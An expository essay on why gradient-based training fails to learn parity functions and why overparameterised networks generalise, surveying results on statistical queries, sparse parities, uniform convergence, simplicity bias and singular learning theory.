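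This follows from the argument about perpendicular directions. If the queried function takes values between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parity functions can correlate with it more strongly than the tolerance $\tau$. The same answer is acceptable for all the other subsets, so a query with a tolerance of 0.001 eliminates at most a million subsets. With 100 bits, the learner needs about $10^{24}$ queries to eliminate them all.

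The theorem applies to gradient descent on the full data distribution if its gradients have a small error, but not to Gaussian elimination, which combines individual examples. So parity can be easy to learn even though a whole family of learning methods fails on it, whether or not P equals NP.

### When the noise contains the answer

SGD also uses individual examples, so Kearns's theorem does not cover it. Its gradient estimates are noisy, but the noise depends on the labels, which depend on the hidden subset. A learner that could use this noise would have enough information to identify the subset after a few hundred examples.

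The universality proof in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* uses this to turn a network into a computer. One part of the network is a circuit that computes the next step of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Its neurons always operate where the activation function is flat, so their gradients are zero and SGD does not change the circuit. Certain other weights serve as memory. Each stores one bit in its sign, and the circuit controls which signs the next SGD step flips. Training this network runs the other algorithm, and for parities the network reaches close to 100% accuracy in polynomial time.

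This works with one example per step and very little added noise. For larger batches and more noise, the same paper proves a lower bound on the error rate:

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + C\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $m$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise added to the weights at each step. $J$ is the sum of the lengths of the average gradient steps the network would take if the labels were random. $C$ is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets, which is $2^{-n}$ for parities. If $J/\sigma$ is 10, then with 100 bits and a batch of a hundred million examples, the error is at least 40%, so the network has learned little. With a batch of fewer than 160,000 examples, the right-hand side is negative and the bound allows any outcome. Furman and colleagues mention a later result that extends the hardness to SGD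 with moderate batches if the gradients have limited precision.

Practitioners start from random weights, use small batches and don't deliberately add noise. For that case, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* conjectures that both gradient descent and SGD will fail to learn a target from random starting weights, even without added noise, if the target is nearly uncorrelated with the functions that random networks compute. The conjecture is plausible for parities of many bits, and the experiment at 30 bits supports it, but it is not a theorem. The common claim that SGD provably can't learn parity needs these conditions attached.

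### Small hidden subsets

The subsets in the 30-bit experiment had about 15 members on average. If the learner knows that $S$ has only $k$ members, with $k$ much smaller than $n$, far fewer candidates remain. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary training can learn such sparse parities.

| Bits ($n$) | Hidden positions ($k$) | Possible subsets | Result of training |
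|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 45 | learned |
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | learned |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | learned |
| 30 | about 15 | 155 million for $k = 15$ | no better than guessing |

Barak and colleagues tested every combination of 10, 20 or 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 hidden positions. They used 15 network designs, three ways of drawing the starting weights, three loss functions and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, with fresh random examples at every step. In every combination, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, were less robust and needed batches of at least 16 and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. For 50 bits and 3 hidden positions, a network of 100 neurons learned the function even when trained on one example at a time.

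None of this contradicts Kearns's theorem. A statistical query learner whose answers have constant error needs on the order of $n^k$ queries to find $k$ hidden positions, which is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $k$. On small problems, the number of SGD steps also grew roughly like $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$. The exponent was worse on larger problems, so the small ones may make SGD look more efficient than it is.

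SGD also used much more data than the problem requires. Identifying 4 positions out of 30 takes about 15 bits, so a few dozen examples are enough in principle. The training runs could use tens of thousands of steps, each with new examples.

However, a network of 100 neurons still found 3 hidden positions among 50 when Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the training labels at random. The network can't have been doing ordinary Gaussian elimination, which breaks down with far fewer errors because each wrong equation spoils the ones it is combined with.

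All of this assumes that each bit's two values are equally likely. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, so its average is 1/2, and there are 3 hidden positions. The label's average product with a hidden bit is then $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$, and with any other bit it is $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. A learner could find the subset by comparing these averages one bit at a time. Barak and colleagues cite several papers in which networks efficiently learn parities from favourable input distributions.

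### How training finds the subset

During most of a run the error stays near 50%, and then it suddenly drops. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that SGD is not just searching at random for the right subset. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but they saw no such early successes in a million runs. They also trained networks with up to three million neurons. If each neuron searched independently, learning should have sped up in proportion to the number of neurons, but beyond a certain width the training time stopped falling.

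What happens instead is easiest to see in a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Training rewards it for an output that agrees with the label. The gradient for weight $i$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}[\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0]\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if most bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. If position $i$ is in $S$, the extra factor $x_i$ cancels one member of the product, and a parity of $k-1$ bits remains. If it isn't, the product grows to $k+1$ bits. The majority of all the bits is more strongly correlated with the shorter product.

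With five bits and two hidden positions, the first step raises the weights on the hidden positions by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. The neuron can't compute parity, but its weights already show which positions are hidden. With $n$ bits and $k$ hidden positions, the gap shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ as $n$ grows, so detecting it takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples, which is feasible for $k = 3$ but not for $k = 50$.

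The weights on the hidden positions thus grow steadily while the loss looks flat, which Barak and colleagues call hidden progress. Their proof for ReLU networks requires special starting weights and batches of about $n^k$ examples, large enough for a single step to reveal the subset. Why SGD also succeeds with tiny batches remains open.

They also trained networks repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. If the set was neither too small nor very large, the network first memorised all the labels. SGD still found the rule, but only much later, when the network started to predict new strings correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

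### Staircases and intermediate labels

A small change to the target can remove the difficulty. Compare

$$y = x_1 x_2 x_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = x_1 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3$$

In the function on the left, no single bit or product of two bits correlates with $y$, so the learner has to discover all three positions together. The function on the right contains the same three-bit product, but $x_1$ alone also correlates with $y$. After learning $x_1$, the network can multiply it by each of the other bits to find that $x_1 x_2$ correlates with $y$, and then find $x_3$ the same way, searching for only one new position at a time.

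Emmanuel Abbe and others call this the staircase property. Leap complexity is, roughly, the largest number of new inputs a learner must combine at once, so it is 3 for the function on the left and 1 for the function on the right. According to Furman and colleagues, this line of work connects leap complexity to training that moves from one saddle point to the next, flat places where progress stalls for a while. The theory covers only particular families of functions, but it gives a more useful criterion than "contains a parity", because a long product can be learnable if its shorter parts also influence the label.

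Labels for intermediate results can provide the missing steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small pictures of straight lines, each sloping either up or down. An input consisted of $k$ pictures, and its label was the parity of their slopes. One network gave each picture a score, and another combined the scores. The researchers trained the two networks either on the final label alone or on the slope in each picture as well.

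The network learned much faster with the extra labels, even though it trained for only 2,500 steps, compared with 20,000 for the version without them. The gap grew rapidly with the number of pictures, until the version without slope labels made no progress at all. Both versions had the same architecture and task. For the bit version of parity, one could similarly reveal the parity of the first two hidden positions, then of the first three, and so on. Every stage after the first would require finding only one new position.

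### A landscape with no bad local minima

Furman and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a class of models can contain parity without having bad local minima. These are points where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse, even though much better weights exist elsewhere, and people often suspect them when training fails.

A tree tensor network passes information from the leaves of a tree to its root, and each node combines the vectors it receives using a trainable table of numbers. The result is linear in each vector separately, but entries of different vectors are multiplied together. If the vector (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a table with eight entries can represent any logic gate with two inputs. A tree with XOR at every node computes the parity of all its inputs, and replacing some of the XORs with gates that ignore an input gives the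 parities of smaller subsets. Kearns's theorem therefore applies to these networks as well.

Furman and colleagues prove that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum, for every target that the network can represent. "Minimum-norm" means that no other weights compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitely small steps, it stays at minimum-norm points. From any other point that is not optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. They checked the main theorem about minima with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

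They propose instead that the obstacle is a very flat saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads down. They prove that points with zero gradient that aren't global minima occur only where the network uses less than its full capacity. For the parity of $n$ bits, one such point has every table entry equal to 1/2. Close to it, moving a distance $r$ can lower the loss by at most a constant times $r^{n/2+1}$, so gradient descent would have almost no slope to follow. For 128 bits the exponent is 65, so halving the distance divides this bound by $2^{65}$.

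This explanation of why parity is hard seems plausible but incomplete. A saddle slows training only if training passes near it, and Furman and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that passing near saddles is what makes hard targets hard. Their example is also a single function, the parity of all the bits, while Kearns's theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset. Bad local minima can return without conditions such as the squared loss or the tree shape, and some ordinary neural networks are known to have them. The result does show that the absence of bad local minima does not guarantee easy training.

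### One fixed function from number theory

A hardness result about an unknown subset implies little about any single function, because a learner may have that function built in. *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) avoids this problem by restricting the learner. The Möbius function $\mu$ of a whole number is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides the number. Otherwise it is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, $\mu(6) = 1$, $\mu(30) = -1$ and $\mu(12) = 0$. When $\mu$ is nonzero, its sign gives the parity of the number of prime factors, but the number's digits don't show those factors.

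Pozdnyakov gives a fully connected network either the number's digits in a fixed prime base or its remainders after division by many different primes, with each digit or remainder encoded as a point on a circle. The network starts from random Gaussian weights and trains by gradient descent with added noise. Pozdnyakov proves that once the number $d$ of digits or remainders is large enough, the trained network almost never does noticeably better than one that always answers 0. This holds if the number of steps, the bound on gradient size and the inverse of the noise level all grow at most polynomially in $d$.

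The proof uses the symmetry of the starting weights, which makes the learner equally likely to succeed on the Möbius function and on any function produced from it by rotating the circles. The learner can therefore learn one only if it can learn the whole family, and these functions are so weakly correlated that the gradient is nearly the same whichever one is the target. Ohad Shamir's argument about stretched inputs worked in much the same way. The new part is the number theory that shows the correlations are small.

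This result may have little bearing on real training. For digits in a fixed base, the probability of success is below $\exp(-A d^{1/10})$ for some unspecified positive constant $A$. With $d = 1{,}000$ digits, $d^{1/10}$ is only about 2, so we can't conclude anything definite from the theorem about numbers of that size. Pozdnyakov also points out that the assumptions are easy to break. A transformer that learns its own representation of the digits and is trained by SGD would break them, for example, but Pozdnyakov expects that it would fail too.

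Some experiments by David Lowry-Duda also suggest a weakness in gradient descent. Transformers given a number's remainders learned to predict, better than chance, whether its Möbius function was 0, but struggled to predict the function's value. But nobody knows a fast way to compute the function without factoring the number. Parity is better evidence of the weakness because another method solves it easily.

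### Is SGD a Bayesian learner?

Some researchers describe SGD as an approximately Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner gives every possible function a prior probability, discards those that the data rule out, and weights the rest by their probabilities when it predicts. If SGD works this way and simpler functions have higher priors, that would explain why networks generalise well.

Parity is a counterexample to the strong form of this idea. Suppose that a function's prior probability halves with every extra bit in its description. Specifying which of 100 positions a parity function uses takes 100 bits, while storing 200 arbitrary labels takes about 200. After 200 examples, a Bayesian learner with this prior would give the true parity function a much higher probability than a lookup table. Gradient-based training doesn't find the function, even though it can be found in a million steps of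 arithmetic.

The proposed explanation is that a function is learnable only if training can build it from simpler pieces, each of which lowers the loss and can be found without extreme luck. A staircase function can be built this way, but a parity over many bits can't, because finding all but one of the bits in its subset doesn't lower the loss.

Exact Bayesian learning is often computationally infeasible, so falling short of it is generally not a defect specific to SGD. Parity is an exception, because the ideal answer takes little computation to find.

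The experiments on sparse parity raise a better objection to the incremental-path idea. Finding part of the hidden subset doesn't lower the loss, yet training still succeeds. Barak and colleagues tested networks in which a single layer can compute only the parity of two bits. Such a network gets no useful gradient for a parity of four bits if it is trained one layer at a time, because no pair's parity correlates with the label. But when they trained all the layers of a three-layer network together, all ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps. So the path can include changes in the weights that don't show up in the loss. The incremental-path idea can survive only if these hidden changes count as progress, which makes it much harder to tell in advance which functions have a path.

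It is also unclear how much of this matters for language or images, since nobody has shown that those tasks require finding a parity over many bits. If they contain something similar, training may avoid the difficulty by learning easier related problems first and reaching a solution that works but isn't the best. A Bayesian description could also be accurate for small changes around a trained network, even if it doesn't describe the whole course of training.

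Kearns's theorem applies to a learner whose only information about the subset comes from averages over labelled strings, so it doesn't limit what a trained system can do. For example, a language model can solve a parity puzzle by writing a program for Gaussian elimination, which it learned about from text.

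## Networks that can memorise random labels but learn simple rules

Training fails to find parity, even though parity is a short rule. But when a large network is trained on photographs, it usually learns a rule that works on new ones too. It could instead bring its training error to zero by memorising every training photograph, which wouldn't help on new ones. The classical theorems about learning don't predict that training will find a rule that works on new photographs.

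### Every learner fails somewhere

A rule that labels each seven-bit string 0 or 1 is a list of 128 labels, so there are $2^{128}$ such rules, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels of 64 strings. Then $2^{64}$ rules fit those labels, and exactly half of those rules give any other string the label 1. Averaged over all rules, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen strings right, so a learner that does better on some rules must do worse on others.

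This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, cite a more general version, in which every learning algorithm, including neural networks, has some data distribution on which it will probably have a high error. The bad case need not be one anybody cares about, since almost all of the $2^{128}$ rules look like coin flips. But the theorem does show that a network that learns well must have an inductive bias that suits its task.

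### Capacity and uniform convergence

The classical explanation of successful learning is that the learner chooses from a limited set of functions. For one fixed function, the error on a large random sample is close to the error on new data, just as a good opinion poll is close to the election result. But a learner chooses its function after seeing the sample, and in a rich enough set some function will fit by luck. Theorists therefore look for uniform convergence, which means that the two errors are close for all functions in the set $H$ at once:

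$$\Pr_S\Big[\sup_{h \in H} \big|L_D(h) - L_S(h)\big| \le \epsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $L_S(h)$ is the error of $h$ on the training set $S$, $L_D(h)$ is its error on new data from the same distribution (the true error), and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. The difference between the two errors is the generalisation gap.

Whether uniform convergence holds for every data distribution depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $H$, the largest number of points that functions in $H$ can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3 because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

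Enough data guarantees a small gap between training and test error, whatever the distribution, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, but counting parameters can mislead. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

### The same network on true and random labels

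Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks twice, once on the true labels and once after replacing every label with a random one. CIFAR10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million in a thousand classes. These are the results without regularisers, the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation:

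| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512, CIFAR10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

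Random labels have no pattern to learn, so test accuracy is no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the networks Zhang and colleagues trained still fit the random labels in the training set. The researchers hadn't adjusted any training settings for these labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

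Capacity alone cannot explain why these networks generalise. For the small Inception network, the generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture and training method has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points to be correct for random labels. At best, it therefore guarantees an error of at most 90% on true labels, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

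The small Inception network, which has 1.6 million weights, memorised the random labels through ordinary training. The set of functions that training can reach is therefore also too rich, even if it is far smaller than the set the network can represent.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct examples with $d$ inputs. The construction uses a weighted sum of the inputs to give every example a different number, and sorts the examples by that number. It assigns each example a ReLU neuron that switches on just below that example's number. The first example activates only the first neuron, so that neuron's output weight can be set to give the right label. The second example activates the first two neurons, so the second output weight can be set to correct the remaining error, and so on. For CIFAR10 this takes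 about 102,000 weights.

Regularisers improve test accuracy, but they don't fully explain why these networks generalise. They raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, and accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 77.84%. Even without them, the ImageNet accuracy was hundreds of times better than guessing. Most of the networks still memorised random labels with some of the regularisers on. The exception was a small version of AlexNet, an older image network, which failed to fit random labels when training penalised large weights.

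*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labelled CIFAR10 pictures and then on fresh pictures with true labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because a network learns properties of the pictures even when the labels are meaningless. Under other conditions it hurt the second stage, because the later layers had become too specialised.

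### A bound that fails on good functions

Experiments with random labels show which functions training can reach, but the true labels of photographs aren't random. A theorist could therefore consider only the functions that training produces on the real task, and try to prove uniform convergence for those. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this can fail.

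They first checked existing bounds on five-layer networks trained one example at a time to read handwritten digits. As the number $m$ of training examples grew, the test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, whereas a useful bound should tighten with more data. The bounds behaved better when the networks trained on larger batches, so the result casts doubt on those bounds but doesn't rule out better ones.

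The proof uses a linear classifier. Every input has a short signal part $x_1$ and a long noise part $x_2$, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The signal is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$. The noise consists of $D$ random numbers from a normal distribution with variance $32/D$, and has nothing to do with the label. The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which gives

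$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\, x_{2,i}$$

So $w_1$ has learned the signal, and $w_2$ has stored the noise from every training example. The table shows the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive total means a correct answer.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | near 0 | right |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | right |
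| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | about −32 | wrong |

The noise hardly matters for new examples as long as $D$ is much larger than $m$. But if we negate the noise in the whole training set $S$, we get a data set $S'$ on which the classifier is always wrong. And $S'$ is exactly as likely as $S$, because the normal distribution is symmetric.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function, and each $S'$ is bad mainly for the classifier learned from $S$. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, the excluded sets and their mirror images together have probability at most 1/2, so many pairs $S$ and $S'$ remain. For each of these pairs, the classifier learned from $S$ has a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on $S'$. The bound must therefore be close to 1, its largest possible value, even though every remaining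 function generalises well.

For a real network, Nagarajan and Kolter relied on an experiment. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The network learned the task, and its test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere, keeping its direction from the centre, and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 60,000. Its boundary between the classes was roughly right but bulged around each training point.

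They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a function that is simple on a large scale, with many tiny fluctuations. These rarely affect predictions on new data, but they make the bound useless.

### How much the construction proves

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that proofs based on uniform convergence fail on data built to defeat them, but leaves open whether they must fail on photographs. Nagarajan and Kolter also state that the theorem doesn't rule out such proofs working when training uses explicit regularisers. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the classical theory. Uniform convergence is necessary for learning that must work on every distribution, but one algorithm can do well on one distribution without it.

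Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, object that the theorem concerns an unimportant kind of failure. Its bad case is a classifier with low true error but high error on a training set it was not trained on, whereas the usual worry is low training error and high true error. The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and true error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but reply that existing techniques prove two-sided bounds.

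Zhou and colleagues also found a version of uniform convergence that works in a similar setting, linear regression with noisy data and many irrelevant inputs. They consider only functions that fit the training data perfectly and have small weights. Together these conditions guarantee a low error, but neither is enough alone. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) also finds that all perfect fits with small enough weights generalise in linear regression. This is reassuring because practical training may not find the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

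Another defence replaces the trained classifier with a cleaner relative. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the generalisation gap of a classifier $h$ into three parts, using a substitute $q$:

$$L_D(h) - L_S(h) = [L_D(h) - L_D(q)] + [L_D(q) - L_S(q)] + [L_S(q) - L_S(h)]$$

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle part. In the linear example, $q$ can be the classifier with $w_2$ set to zero, which has few parameters and a good bound. The other two parts need a separate argument that the stored noise does little harm, so uniform convergence is only part of the explanation.

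Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, attributed the failure on the two spheres to the data set and to ReLU networks' preference for classifying inputs by direction. If a ReLU network has no offsets, doubling the input doubles the output, so the sign of the output depends only on the input's direction. Such a network gives a point and its copy on the other sphere the same label, although their correct labels differ. Bachmann and colleagues proved that a large enough offset in the output layer removes the problem for infinitely wide networks, and they confirmed the remedy in experiments. They doubted that the failure matters for more realistic data. Their explanation does not cover the linear example.

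Uniform convergence is therefore still useful, but each successful version relies on some knowledge of the function that training finds, such as the size of its weights or how much of it is removable noise.

### Counting the functions of seven bits

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) randomly drew the weights of a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs up to ten billion times, and recorded which of the $2^{128}$ possible functions it computed each time. Some functions appeared many times, and their frequencies differed by many orders of magnitude. If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no function twice.

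The frequent functions were simple. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin flips. A function of seven bits can be written as a string of 128 labels, one for each input, so the definition applies to it too.

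Simple strings are rare. Fewer than $2^{100}$ programs are shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one in 250 million 128-bit strings can be output by such a program. A random network is therefore very different from a random function.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind many file compressors. It reads the string from left to right and counts how many new patterns appear. With this measure, the upper limit on a function's frequency fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, though a simple function can still be rare. Other researchers measure complexity differently, for instance by counting the linear pieces in the function.

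In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues developed the idea by treating how often random networks produce each function as a Bayesian prior. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, but the prior falls exponentially, so the two roughly cancel. Without that cancellation, complex functions would dominate the simple ones among those that fit the data. When the researchers weakened the bias by using a different activation function and much larger random weights, the networks generalised worse on simple targets. By combining the prior with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, they also predicted fairly accurately which functions SGD found.

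This is good evidence about small networks with tiny inputs. It is harder to extend to photographs, where nobody can list all the possible functions and every measure of complexity is only a rough approximation.

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared larger networks during training with simpler classifiers. Early in training, a linear classifier could account for almost all of the network's success. Later the network learned more complicated patterns and largely kept what it had already learned, which resembles the incremental learning of staircase functions.

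### Gradient descent or the architecture

This bias has two main possible sources. Gradient descent might steer towards simple functions, or so many of the architecture's possible weight settings might produce simple functions that almost any search would find one.

When many weights fit the training data equally well, gradient descent on a linear model still favours a particular solution. Suppose a model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ must output 5 for the input (2, 1). Infinitely many weights do this, including (0, 5) and (2, 1). Every gradient step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, so weights that start at zero stay on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1). Training stops at (2, 1), the only point on that line that gives the right output. Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues note that the same holds for any linear model with more weights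 than training examples.

Their experiments also show that this explains little. A related method that fits the training data perfectly with the smallest possible norm (the square root of that sum) misread only 1.2% of handwritten digits without a regulariser. After a standard transformation of the images, the error halved, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. If a smaller norm made a solution better, the error should have risen too.

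Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the second candidate in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. One of their methods drew random weights until a network fit the training examples. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by SGD, so gradient descent can't be necessary for generalisation in these cases. But random search is feasible only for very small training sets. If each of 20 labels has an even chance of being right, it takes about a million draws to get them all right, and fitting 50,000 labels this way is infeasible. The experiment therefore can't show whether gradient descent helps further on the larger data sets people normally use.

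If the architecture causes the simplicity bias, changing the architecture should change the bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) used several measures of complexity to test this on networks with random weights. ReLU networks tended to compute simple functions, but networks with some other activation functions tended to compute more complex ones. Simplicity bias is therefore not a general property of neural networks, but the popular designs have it, perhaps because people kept the designs that worked.

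I find no conflict between these findings and a real role for gradient descent.

The architecture determines what fraction of the possible weight settings produce each function. Gradient descent can reach a function only if there is a path it can follow from the starting weights. The experiments on parity show that this restriction can be severe.

### When the simplest cue is the wrong one

A bias towards simple rules can also reduce accuracy. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle always matched, so either half was enough to determine the label. Networks trained on these pictures used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, accuracy fell to chance, although the vehicle still matched the label. They also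 found that networks could rely on a simple cue when a more complex one predicted the label better, which lowers accuracy even on data like the training data.

The bias also suits some tasks better than others. In a 2025 study cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and others found that ReLU networks were nearly optimal for classifying images but a poor choice for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

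### Can older bounds explain it?

If trained networks are simple, a bound that rewards simplicity might succeed where capacity failed. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues for this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). The bound he uses is decades old in its essentials. For a single function, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Now divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among all functions, and give each function $h$ with complexity $K(h)$ the share $2^{-K(h)}$. With suitably encoded programs these shares add up to at most 1. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function satisfies

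$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The number of weights doesn't appear in this bound. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10 and $\delta = 0.01$, a function that fits them all and has a description of 2,000 bits has a true error of at most 12%. A function that fits random labels needs roughly 166,000 bits, because each of the 50,000 labels carries about 3.3 bits, and the bound then exceeds 100%. Unlike a bound on capacity, this one can differ between a network that has learned a simple rule and the same network after it has memorised random labels.

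It also suggests why larger networks often do better. As a network grows, its test error may fall, rise near the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. A larger network can represent every perfect fit available to a smaller one, and possibly a simpler fit, so a learner that prefers simple fits can benefit from the extra size. Wilson adds that none of this is unique to neural networks. He and Pavel Izmailov had reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, an older statistical method with a strong preference for smooth functions.

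It is hard to find a short description of an actual network. Storing the small Inception network's weights at the usual 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits, which makes the bound useless. Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds by compressing networks heavily, but these bounds apply to the compressed network, not the original. This matters for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, because the noise it stores takes a long description. They show that bounds which give each function its own value also fail for this classifier. To get a useful bound, researchers have to remove the noise and then argue separately that the original classifier behaves like the cleaned version.

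Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a set of functions to generalisation, whatever the functions in the set are like. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more basic objection that they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual function. The length of a function's description depends on the programming language, and any given function has a short description in some language. Wilson's bound holds for every language fixed in advance, but it is useful only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in that language. That depends on the data, and calling the preference for simple functions "Occam's razor" doesn't explain why they would.

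Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) make the missing assumption explicit in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They argue that real data sets have much lower complexity than randomly drawn ones, and that neural networks are also biased toward low complexity. As evidence, they report that image networks could compress data from unrelated fields, and that even language models with random weights tended to generate simple sequences. This would make the no-free-lunch theorem mostly irrelevant in practice, because it averages over tasks that are almost all noise.

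The assumption that the data are simple is plausible, but it doesn't explain why they are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers. One is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people introduce simple patterns when they collect and organise data. A third is that each field has its own kind of structure, as in work by Batterman and Woodward on the statistics of natural images, in which case no general principle of simplicity is needed.

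Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the short program. A parity function on 100 bits has a very short description, but gradient descent still fails to learn it. Fortnow proves a related result about pseudorandom generators. A generator's output has a short program, but any efficiently computable model that fits such outputs at least as well as a model of fair coin flips must be almost identical to it. The theorem also requires that the model give no string an extremely small probability. So networks are at best biased towards functions that are both simple and reachable by training, rather than towards all functions of low Kolmogorov complexity.

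### Does gradient descent choose as a Bayesian would?

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures simplicity without choosing a programming language. It looks at how many settings of the weights are nearly optimal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it with small examples. Consider two possible loss functions of two weights $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and ask what share of the weights has a loss below 0.0001:

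| Loss | Shape of the lowest points | Share of weights with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| $a^2 + b^2$ | a single point | about 0.008% |
| $a^2 b^2$ | two crossing lines | about 5.6% |

Both losses have two weights, but the second has about 700 times as many low-loss settings. The share of weight settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second. For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss in $d$ dimensions it is $d/2$, but neural networks resemble the second loss, because many different weight settings compute the same function.

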